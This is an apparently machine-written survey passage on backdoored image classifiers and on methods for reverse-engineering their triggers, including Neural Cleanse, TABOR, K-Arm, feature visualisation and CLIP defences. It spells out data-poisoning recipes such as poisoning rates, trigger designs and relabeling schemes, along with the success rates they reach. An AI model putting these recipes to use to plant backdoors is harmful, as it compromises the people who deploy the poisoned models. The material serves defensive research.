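# Reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in image classifiers with generative image priors

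## Backdoored image classifiers and what it means to recover a trigger

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden association that an attacker plants in the network during training. The backdoored classifier handles ordinary images about as well as a clean one. But when an image contains a trigger, which may be a sticker, an object or a distortion of the whole picture, the classifier outputs a class that the attacker chose. Trigger inversion means trying to work out the trigger from the trained classifier, often so that a person can inspect the trigger and judge whether the network is safe to use.

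The obvious way to recover a trigger is to adjust an image's pixels until the classifier gives the suspect answer, but the result is often unrecognizable noise. Some researchers therefore use generative models, which are networks that produce realistic images, to limit the search to recognizable pictures. These pictures are easier to interpret, but the generator adds realistic detail whether or not the classifier responds to it. It can therefore be hard to tell which details reflect the classifier's behavior and which come only from the generator.

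### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

Most backdoors in the research literature come from data poisoning, in which the attacker alters part of the training data and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels. They picked 10% of the photographs at random, stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed their labels to class 0. Then they trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on all the photographs in the usual way. Because every image with the square was labelled 0, the link between the two was about the easiest thing in the data to learn.

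After training, the backdoored model assigned 97.30% of the test images that carried the square to class 0, the target class. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR). In clean models the same square gave an ASR of about 10%, chance level with ten classes. The backdoored ResNet-18 classified 78.90% of unaltered images correctly (a single figure for four different attacks) and the clean one 79.04%, so checking accuracy on ordinary test images would not reveal the backdoor.

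In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier and $B$ the operation that adds the trigger. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker wants

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y),$$

where $c$ gives the label that should replace the correct one. In the white-square case $c(y)$ is always 0. An attacker can also limit the backdoor to a source class, so that the trigger works on, say, stop signs and on nothing else. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how to do this. Their document is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme whose test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. To tie a trigger to one source class, the team also put it on images of other classes and left those labels correct, which forced the network to learn the combination of trigger and class.

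*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the technique and used it to poison a traffic-sign detector, a network that locates signs as well as naming them. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square on them, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Gu et al. also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another version of the detector, trained to give random wrong labels, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. A backdoor can therefore leave a fairly distinct trace inside the network, and trigger inversion depends on some such trace existing.

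### Kinds of trigger

The white square and the Post-it note are patches, fixed patterns that cover a small region and leave the other pixels unchanged. Patches need very little poisoned training data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to test how well people could find them. Their patches, which included a smiley and a strawberry, were 64 × 64 pixels and appeared at random positions in 224 × 224 images. Poisoning one image in 3,000 was enough for ASRs between 92% and 98%.

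A localised trigger can also be an object in the scene. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) overlaid a pair of purple sunglasses on faces, and 57 poisoned images among some 600,000 gave an ASR above 90%. The paper counted a success only when the classifier gave the target class a probability above 0.85, a stricter rule than most, so ASRs from different papers are not always comparable. For their natural-object triggers, Casper and colleagues ran a detector over the training set to find photographs that already contained a fork, for instance, and relabelled these as "cicada" without editing any pixels. They relabelled about one image in 1,500 per object, twice the share used for patches, yet the ASRs were much lower, between 31% and 43%. A fork varies in shape, size and angle from one photograph to the next, which probably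 makes it harder to learn than a patch.

Other triggers change the whole image. The blended pattern of Chen and colleagues mixes a second picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, faintly into the first:

$$B(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x .$$

With a small $\alpha$ the cartoon is hard to notice, and 115 poisoned images could raise the ASR above 80%. A style trigger redraws the image in the texture of another image, such as one of jaguar fur or wood grain. The four that Casper and colleagues planted reached ASRs of 82% to 100%. The TrojAI team similarly used colour filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole image. Reese and colleagues remark that such filters violate the assumption, common to many inversion methods, that the trigger is a compact patch.

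Warping adds no content to the image. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) laid a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the image, shifted each point slightly in a random direction, and interpolated between them to get a smooth distortion. They applied this same distortion to every poisoned image and got an ASR of 99.55% on CIFAR-10. In a viewing test, people misjudged 28% of the images, against less than 8% for each of four older kinds of trigger. The result depends on the training. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for at most 20 epochs (passes through the data) and reached only 60.29% with a warping trigger on the same dataset.

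In all of these attacks, the attacker applies one rule to every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, instead trained an encoder network to hide a short string of text in each image as faint noise over the whole picture, and the noise differs from image to image. They call an attack sample-specific if no two different images receive the same trigger. A defender therefore can't find a single pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to the target class. Abad and colleagues also call warping sample-specific, although it applies the same distortion each time. The label makes sense because warping a picture of a dog changes different pixels from warping a picture of a lorry, so a search for a fixed pixel pattern would fail against either attack.

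Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) study semantic backdoors in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. The attacker puts a whole category of images unrelated to the classifier's task into one class, so there is no separate trigger that could be added to an image. They poisoned CIFAR-10 models by assigning a broad category from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other subjects, to one of the ten classes. The poisoned class often became a catch-all for unfamiliar images. K-Arm, an inversion-based detector that looks for small triggers, largely failed on these backdoors. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.36 on normally trained CIFAR-10 models and 0 on models for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At most, an inversion method could recover a picture of a typical member of the added category. Reese and colleagues use "semantic backdoor"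 differently, for natural-object triggers such as a red car in an otherwise ordinary photograph.

### What the defender has, and what a gradient finds

In TrojAI's setting, the defender gets a trained model from a vendor or a public repository. They have the network's weights and can run it on any image, but they may not have the training data, and they don't know whether there is a trigger or what it is. Many methods also assume the defender has a modest set of clean images to test possible triggers on. Because the target class is unknown, the defender may have to search for a trigger for each class. If the backdoor might also be limited to images from a particular source class, a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 source-target pairs to consider.

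The weights are worth a lot, because they allow the defender to compute gradients. Training a network means working out, for every weight, how a small change in it would change the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and then nudging all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculus works with the roles exchanged. The defender freezes the weights, picks a suspected target class $t$, and works out for every pixel how a small change in its value would affect the loss for $t$. Each step then moves the image a little:

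$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta \,\nabla_x L\big(f(x_k), t\big),$$

where $L$ is low when the classifier gives $t$ a high probability and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is what it means to follow a gradient back to the input. With a single neuron in place of the class output, the same procedure is called feature visualisation. If the classifier has learnt that a white square means class 0, then whitening the pixels in that corner should lower the loss, and the search has a reason to draw the square.

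The search can also lower the loss without finding the trigger. Even a small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a coordinated shift in all of them, each too slight to notice, can make the network assign the image to another class. Such a shift is called an adversarial perturbation, and clean networks are vulnerable to it too. Gu and colleagues describe these perturbations as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there on purpose. The gradient doesn't show which of the two is lowering the loss. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) observe that minimising only the classification loss tends to produce random-looking adversarial noise.

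Abad and colleagues ran this kind of search on their backdoored CIFAR-10 model, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The search sent 98.18% of images to the target class, but they point out that this does not show it used the backdoor. A planted trigger can make the network classify a picture of a cat as "dog", but so can features that the network associates with dogs.

One sensible response is to search for a single pattern that works on many images, since a planted patch does this and noise tailored to one image may not. This helps, but some noise patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, also mislead a network on many images. The TrojAI organisers tried to make triggers easier to distinguish from adversarial perturbations by making their models as resistant to those perturbations as they reasonably could. Confusion between the two still affected results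 throughout the programme. Even so, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

### Image generators as priors

In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before looking at the evidence. In trigger inversion, the evidence is the classifier's response, and the prior is an assumption about which images are plausible triggers. Pixel-space searches use hand-written priors, for example that the trigger is small or that neighbouring pixels have similar colours. A generative prior comes from a network that has learnt what images look like from a large collection of them.

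A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image, while the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed, and small changes in $z$ usually produce small changes in the image. To use the generator as a prior, the defender searches over latent vectors instead of pixels for the $z$ that minimises $L(f(G(z)), t)$. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator. As long as the generator stays fixed, the search can only reach images that the generator can produce, which excludes most adversarial noise.

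A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, random noise in varying amounts covers real images, and the network learns to estimate what lies underneath. To generate a picture it starts from pure noise and cleans it up a little at a time, often over dozens of steps or more. A defender can add a push from the suspect classifier's gradient at each step, so that the picture drifts towards class $t$ while the denoising keeps pulling it towards something realistic. Roughly speaking, the procedure looks for an image $x$ with a high value of

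$$\log p(x) + \lambda \log p_f(t \mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ is how plausible the diffusion model makes the image, $p_f(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. When $\lambda$ is small the result is a realistic picture that may have little to do with the classifier. When it is very large, adversarial noise can creep back in.

Sun and Kolter object that a standard generator could not produce the backdoor because it was not trained on it. How much this matters surely depends on the trigger. A generator trained on everyday photographs will have had many forks in its training data, but it is unlikely to produce a 3 × 3 white square in a corner, and even less likely to reproduce one particular slight warp.

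### When has a method recovered the trigger?

A defender can measure a recovered trigger's attack success rate (ASR) without knowing anything about the attack, by applying the trigger to clean images and counting how many the model assigns to the target class. Measuring likeness, meaning how closely the recovered trigger resembles the planted one, requires the planted trigger, which is available to researchers who built the backdoor themselves but not to a defender in the field. Sun and Kolter ask that a good inversion method recover triggers that both work and resemble the planted one, and they call the second property being "faithful". Other papers use the word in that sense too, though it would better suit a separate property.

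That property is faithfulness to the classifier, meaning how far the picture shows what the classifier itself responds to rather than what the prior has supplied. Faithfulness can differ from likeness to the planted trigger even when no generator is involved. When Nguyen and Tran first trained classifiers on warped images, the ASR was high, but the networks had learnt to detect pixel-level artefacts of the warping operation instead of the warp. (They fixed this by adding images with randomly disturbed warps and correct labels.) For one of those early networks, a recovered trigger that showed the artefacts would have been faithful but would have looked nothing like what the attacker had in mind. An accurate drawing of the warp would have been unfaithful, because the network was not detecting the warp. Low likeness is also not a sure sign of failure, since patterns quite unlike the planted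 trigger can set off the same backdoor.

Readability is how well people can interpret the image, and it is measured by asking them to name or recognise the trigger. A readable image doesn't necessarily meet the other two criteria. Adversarial noise can have an ASR near 100% and be exactly what the classifier responds to, yet be meaningless to a human inspector. With a generative prior, the risk is that the image is readable but misleading. Casper and colleagues warn that, without further tests, it is unclear whether a readable synthetic image affects the network through the features that people recognise in it or through "hidden motifs". For example, an inspector may report a fork when the classifier was responding to a faint texture on the handle.

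## Searching pixel space for a trigger

### Neural Cleanse

Most pixel-space searches for a trigger descend from a method that Wang, Yao and colleagues described in *Neural Cleanse* in 2019. It starts from a guess about size. Getting a clean network to assign every image to one class usually takes a large change, because the change has to outweigh whatever else the images show. In a backdoored network the planted trigger already does this for the target class, and attackers keep triggers small so that nobody notices them. If $\delta_i$ is the size of the smallest change that sends every image to class $i$, $t$ is the target class and $T$ is the planted trigger, then

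$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i .$$

The first inequality holds almost by definition if the trigger works on nearly every image. The second relies on the assumption that the attacker chose a small trigger and that no other class happens to have a small shortcut.

Neural Cleanse represents a candidate trigger as two grids the size of the image. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern $p$ holds a colour for each pixel. Together they turn a clean image $x$ into the blended input

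$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern covers the image completely, where it is 0 the image shows through unchanged, and a value of 0.3 mixes in 30% of the pattern. A sticker would need only zeros and ones. The values in between are there so that gradient descent can grow or shrink the mask in small steps.

The search applies the same $m$ and $p$ to every image in a set $X$ of clean images, and looks for the pair that minimises

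$$\sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x'), t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The L1 norm $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of covered pixels. Without this penalty, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class $t$, which would give the defender no information about a backdoor. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller mask but a lower ASR, so Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search to keep more than 99% of the clean images classified as $t$ once the patch was applied. The result is roughly the smallest patch that meets this threshold. The defender repeats the search for each possible target class.

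The last step is to check whether one class has a suspiciously small mask. Suppose the runs on a ten-class model give L1 norms of 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 101, 99, 103 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 4.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5, 5.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 79.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 3.7, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. The last class has an index of 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21, well above the cut-off of 2, while the next highest index is only 1.5. The outlier inflates the ordinary standard deviation to about 24, so by that measure the last class would be only 3 standard deviations below the mean. Neural Cleanse ignores unusually large masks, since they only show that a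 class is hard to reach.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, for digits, traffic signs and two collections of faces, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six models and below 2 for all the clean versions. The test separated individual classes less well. In the face model with 1,283 classes, it flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target.

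All the recovered triggers had attack success rates above 97.5%, but the L1 norms of the masks show that some resembled the planted triggers much more closely than others.

| Model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
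| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the white square, though often with stray colours and missing pixels. The penalty removes any pixel the network doesn't need, and the network may never have learnt the exact square. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger looked different from the original and was in a different part of the image. That attack designs the trigger to activate particular neurons, and many other patterns activate them too.

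The recovered triggers activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor, which suggests that they were reasonably faithful even when they looked little like the planted ones. But they didn't activate all the neurons that the planted triggers did. Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger for Trojan Square to decide which neurons to remove. After they removed 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

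An attacker can defeat the outlier test fairly easily. On 32 × 32 traffic signs, a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels produced a mask about as large as those of the clean classes. Planting separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 classes also hid them, because small masks were no longer unusual. The inversion still worked on these multiple backdoors, and a person looking through the recovered triggers would have seen something close to the planted ones. When nine squares in different positions all led to the same class, one run of the inversion found only one of them.

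### What later penalties assume

Neural Cleanse favors small masks, but a small mask can still consist of scattered dots. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) ran a basic mask-and-pattern search on a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign classifier and examined the incorrect triggers it found. Some were scattered or very large. Others were compact but worked by covering the sign. Even the correct ones tended to extend beyond the edges of the planted trigger.

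TABOR adds four penalties in response. The first is for large masks, and also for leftover colour outside the mask. The second adds up squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which is high when the mask is scattered. The other two use the classifier:

$$R_3 = \lambda_5\, L\big(f((1-m)\odot x),\, y\big), \qquad R_4 = \lambda_6\, L\big(f(m \odot p),\, t\big).$$

$R_3$ is low if the classifier still gives the correct label $y$ when the area under the trigger is blacked out, so it discourages masks that cover the sign. $R_4$ is low if the classifier assigns class $t$ to the trigger alone, with no image behind it. This should remove pixels that add nothing.

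Each of these is a guess about the attacker. Guo and colleagues state that they consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, because they argue that a trigger in the middle would hide the object and attract attention. $R_4$ also assumes that the trigger works on its own, which they don't discuss. If the backdoor works only on one source class, the network has learnt a combination of trigger and object, and the trigger alone may do nothing. When Casper and colleagues applied TABOR to their trojaned ImageNet classifier, they first reproduced its results on small triggers and then had to retune it. For the style triggers, they fixed a uniform mask over the whole image and relaxed the penalties, which removed most of what distinguishes TABOR.

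A less specific assumption is that the trigger is in one piece. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, built a penalty around it, in a method also known as TopoTrigger. Picture the mask as a landscape in which height is the mask value, flooded to above the highest peak. As the water falls, each peak emerges as an island at some level (its birth) and later joins a higher island at the saddle between them (its death). A peak that stands well above its saddle is a separate piece of the trigger. The penalty is

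$$L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_{q \neq q^*} \big(\text{birth}(q) - \text{death}(q)\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all peaks $q$ except the most prominent one, $q^*$. The gradient lowers each minor peak and raises the saddle next to it, until the piece either disappears or merges with the main one. The trigger can have any shape and be anywhere in the image.

TopoTrigger also avoids a separate run for each class. It pushes an image away from its correct label without choosing a target class. Because a single run may end at a class other than the backdoor's target, the method does three runs per image, with a second penalty that keeps each new trigger different from the earlier ones. A separate network then predicts whether the model has a backdoor from the triggers' size, position and number of pieces.

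On the fourth round of TrojAI models, Hu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92, against 0.58 for Neural Cleanse and 0.52 for TABOR. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The two priors explain only a small part of this gap. The AUC was still 0.89 without the topological penalty, and 0.85 with a single trigger per image. Much of the rest probably comes from the judging network, which was trained on hundreds of models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The AUC was 0.77 with 25 such models, and a defender outside a competition may have none. Neural Cleanse is also sensitive to its settings, so a low score in another group's comparison may be partly due to poor settings.

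The search was also slow. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in all. Backdoors limited to a source class take much longer to find. A model with $N$ classes needs $N$ searches for triggers that work on inputs from any class and $N(N-1)$ for triggers specific to a source-target pair, or $N^2$ in total. For a TrojAI model with 23 classes, that is 529 searches. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model within 15 hours.

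Wang and colleagues had suggested stopping early and continuing only with the most promising classes, but the target class may not be among them. In one TrojAI model with 14 classes, its mask was still larger than most after 10 steps, so it missed a shortlist of five. K-Arm instead treats the choice as a gambler's problem with many slot machines, or "arms", whose payouts are unknown. It runs every possible search for two short rounds, then picks one search to continue in each later round. It usually picks one whose mask is small and still shrinking quickly, but with enough randomness that a neglected search can be resumed. The mask for a clean class tends to shrink at first and then get stuck, while the mask for the target class keeps shrinking. K-Arm led the TrojAI leaderboard when Shen and colleagues submitted the paper, and they report 31% better accuracy than Neural Cleanse.

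The scheduling speeds up the search but doesn't widen the range of triggers the search can represent. Shen and colleagues leave out large triggers such as colour filters.

### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern can describe a sticker, but not a warp or a change of style. In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods assumed a static pattern in the image and therefore failed to detect models with style triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for what triggered images have in common inside the network. A warp changes images of a dog and a lorry in different places, but if it causes the network to classify both as $t$, some of the features computed from the two warped images should be similar.

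To use this, FeatureRE cuts the classifier into two parts, $f = b \circ a$, where $a$ turns an image into internal features and $b$ turns the features into a label. It then trains a small network $F$ that alters images. Training pushes $f(F(x))$ towards class $t$, keeps $F(x)$ close to $x$, and requires a selected group of features in $a(F(x))$ to have nearly the same values for every image. The recovered trigger is an operation, so it can be inspected only by comparing images before and after $F$ alters them.

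UNICORN, a 2023 method, puts patches and transformations into one formula. It searches for a mask and a pattern in a space that it learns at the same time:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot p\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a network that converts an image into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ is a second network that converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the blended input of Neural Cleanse. For a colour filter, $\phi$ might separate colour from shape, and a fixed pattern in the colour part would describe the filter for every image.

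BTI-DBF, from 2024, first looks for a subset of the classifier's internal features that is both necessary and sufficient for classifying clean images correctly. It then trains a network to alter images so that these features are preserved and the remaining ones change as much as possible. If there is a backdoor, the remaining features should include the ones it uses. The method doesn't require guessing the target class or assuming that the trigger is small, but it does depend on the classifier keeping its normal and backdoor features reasonably separate.

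All three methods train networks to produce images, using the suspect classifier and a modest set of clean images. These networks are not generative priors in the usual sense, because they do not capture broadly which images look natural. A network that can learn to warp an image can also learn to add adversarial noise to it. Requiring the result to stay close to the original does not prevent this, so the extra constraints on internal features must.

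### Drawing an image from scratch

A second group of pixel-space methods comes from research on understanding ordinary networks. Feature visualisation starts from a random image rather than a photograph and changes it to increase the output for one class or the activation of a neuron inside the network. If a classifier has learnt to associate forks with the class "cicada", the image that most strongly activates that class might include prongs among the wings and legs.

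Optimising the pixels one by one mostly produces fine-grained noise, so researchers optimise a different description of the image. The standard choice is the Fourier basis, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. The search adjusts the strength and position of each wave, with the fine ones scaled down so that they don't dominate. It can still produce any image, but it tends to reach broad shapes first. Another choice is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The search adjusts the network's weights, and neighbouring pixels usually get similar colours. A CPPN isn't trained on photographs, so it favours smooth images but not images of real objects.

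Casper and colleagues used both descriptions to look for the 12 trojans in their classifier, starting from the known target class. They visualised that class's output and neurons in the layer just before it. To choose the neurons, they doubled each neuron's activation in turn on ordinary images and kept the 10 that raised the target class's output most on average. For every trojan they made 100 pictures with each method and kept the 10 with the best loss.

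They also tried adversarial patches, which share features with both groups of methods. The search creates a patch from random noise but judges it by pasting it onto photographs. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't look for a mask. It pastes a fixed-size patch at random positions with random transformations, and it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The random changes favour larger shapes, because noise that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the patch moves. The technique was originally an attack on ordinary networks, so a patch that works is not evidence of a backdoor.

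Researchers disagree about how strongly a prior should guide the search. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow deliberately used only a weak one in Prototype Generation, their entry in a contest to find planted trojans. They describe the method in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). They optimised pixels directly, applying small random shifts and distortions and only a light penalty on fine detail. They accepted that a stronger prior might make the features easier to recognise, but wanted to avoid artefacts that look sensible without representing what the model has learnt. With this method they correctly guessed three of the contest's four secret triggers.

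MACO, an improvement on the Fourier method, goes the other way and restricts the image more tightly. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and searches only over the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\, e^{i\varphi}\big),$$

where $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. The search can't fill the picture with fine noise, because the fine waves are never stronger than in a typical photograph. It can still repeat the same motif all over the image. According to Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, MACO and the plain Fourier method both do this on modern networks, and the results are hard to interpret.

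VITAL changes the goal of the search from making a neuron as active as possible to making the image's internal features resemble those of real reference images. For each channel (one feature measured across the picture), it sorts the values from the new image and the values from the references, and penalises the difference between the two sorted lists. An image with twenty eyes would have too many high values in the eye channel, so the penalty pushes the search to remove most of them. For neurons inside the network, VITAL also weights the features by how much they contribute to the chosen neuron, so that the grass behind a bird doesn't end up in a picture of what a beak detector responds to. Making a class image takes about 40 seconds. Görgün and colleagues report that the pictures are more understandable than those from earlier methods on several measures, including a user study.

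They tested VITAL on standard ImageNet classifiers, though, and it may be poorly suited to finding a backdoor. For a class output, the reference images are ordinary pictures from that class. A defender who collects clean pictures of cicadas will have few or none with forks in them, so the matching would tend to push a fork out of the image. Using the poisoned training images as references would solve this, but a defender who had those would hardly need the visualisation. VITAL uses no generator, but its references have the same drawback as a generative prior, since they make the picture more natural but also limit what it can show.

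### Noise and natural features in place of the trigger

The hand-written penalties exclude some wrong answers, but two kinds keep coming back.

The search can also return adversarial noise, in particular universal perturbations that work on many images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example where Neural Cleanse produced a trigger with near-perfect success for a class that had no backdoor. Comparing mask sizes across classes is supposed to catch this, since the noise should need a larger mask than a planted patch does. But the comparison fails when the planted trigger is itself large. For instance, an attack that adds a natural-looking reflection barely changes how the image looks to a person but gives the mask a large L1 norm, so Neural Cleanse could reconstruct the trigger and still not flag it.

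The other wrong answer the search can return is the normal appearance of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the same paper shows a Neural Cleanse trigger for the class "airplane" that looks like an airplane. Pasting an airplane onto a picture of a frog can produce the answer "airplane", and a clean classifier would respond in much the same way. Shen and colleagues found this problem in a clean TrojAI model for artificial traffic signs. The search pasted onto one sign a shape resembling the symbol in the middle of a similar sign, and Neural Cleanse falsely reported a trojan.

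K-Arm tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural resemblance between classes by searching in both directions. If a small patch turns cats into dogs because the classes are alike, another small patch should turn dogs into cats. A planted trigger usually works in only one direction, so the reverse search should need a much larger patch. The test is sensible, but it would probably be less reliable if the attacker chose two similar classes, because a small natural patch might then work in the reverse direction too, and the backdoor could be mistaken for natural resemblance.

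The problem is worse for feature visualisation, which searches for images that strongly activate the "cicada" output. A good picture of a cicada does this without any trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class output tended to hide subtle features such as trojans behind the stronger natural ones. They changed the objective and added a term that rewards variety among the pictures, so that some might show the less obvious features. They found that the natural features still tended to dominate, and concluded that the method may be hard to use for detecting trojans at scale.

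A natural feature isn't always clearly the wrong answer. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a network develops without any attacker, for example by always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Someone could exploit these much like a planted trigger, so a defender who only wants to know whether the model is safe may be glad to find one. But finding one doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model, and it may distract the defender from a planted trigger for the same class.

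### Pixel-space inversion in 2025 and 2026

Trigger inversion is still in use, and the case for it is stronger with larger networks. The main alternative in the TrojAI programme was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues write that this was fast and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large ones. Inversion lost less of its effectiveness as models grew, but required much more computation.

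Recent research has also adapted this search to CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. The networks give matching pictures and captions similar numerical representations. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible label. The labels can be any text, so a defender can't simply run the search once per class, as Neural Cleanse does.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, use adversarial noise to find the target. They compute one perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general, without aiming at any label, and see which label becomes more common:

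$$t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big),$$

where the two terms are the shares of images that get label $y$ with and without the perturbation. In a backdoored model the errors pile up on the target. Sun and colleagues also found that the perturbed images and the images with the planted trigger remained far apart in the network's internal representation, although both moved towards the target text. So the noise can identify the target label without showing what the trigger looks like.

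Once the target label is known, InverTune searches for a mask and a pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does. Its loss has one term that moves the altered image closer to the target text, two that keep it close to the original in appearance and internal representation, and one that keeps the mask small. The method then uses the recovered trigger to find the neurons that respond to it and retrains them. Against the BadCLIP attack, this reduced the planted trigger's attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%. The drop is good evidence that the recovered trigger activates many of the same neurons as the planted one, but it doesn't measure how similar the two triggers are.

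*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) deals with CLIP models that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task. The company leaves the two main networks unchanged and trains a small additional network that adjusts the text side for each image. An attacker at the company can put the backdoor in this small network. The trigger may be a faint change to the whole image. Jindal and colleagues argue that methods that penalize mask size can't reconstruct such a trigger, because these methods drive a few pixels to extreme values instead.

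CLIP-Inspector therefore has no mask. For each candidate class $c$ it looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that raises the score of $c$ above that of its closest rival, on average over 1,000 unrelated photographs:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad |\delta| \le 4/255 \text{ at every pixel}.$$

Here $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $c$, and $D$ is the set of photographs. The search runs for only 32 steps. A longer search might well find adversarial noise for clean classes too, but within 32 steps a backdoored class typically reaches a high ASR while the others stay near zero. The method combines the ASR and the loss into one score per class, and flags the model if any class's score is more than 2 standard deviations above the average.

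It judged 47 of 50 models correctly, across ten datasets and four attacks. If only ten of the 50 were clean, as the experiment's design suggests, calling every model backdoored would have been right 40 times, so the AUC is more informative. The AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. A few steps of retraining with the recovered perturbations also reduced the backdoor's ASR to below 10%. None of this required a person to recognise the trigger, which would be difficult because a perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel is hard to see.

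## Smoothing the classifier, with and without a diffusion denoiser

Most searches in pixel space use penalties or special image descriptions to keep out adversarial noise. SmoothInv, which Sun and Kolter introduced in 2023, changes the classifier instead. It averages the suspect classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an image, which makes the result harder to change with small perturbations, and then follows the gradient of the average. Sun and Kolter tested it with and without a diffusion model to clean up the noisy copies. They kept the rest of the method the same, so the comparison shows fairly directly how the diffusion model helps and hurts.

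### Why robust classifiers have readable gradients

A classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen perturbations to an image rarely change its prediction. Classifiers are usually made robust by adversarial training, which means training them on perturbed images with the correct labels. Following a robust classifier's gradient towards "dog" adds features to a picture that look like parts of a dog, while following an ordinary classifier's gradient makes the picture grainy. Researchers call the robust classifier's gradients perceptually aligned.

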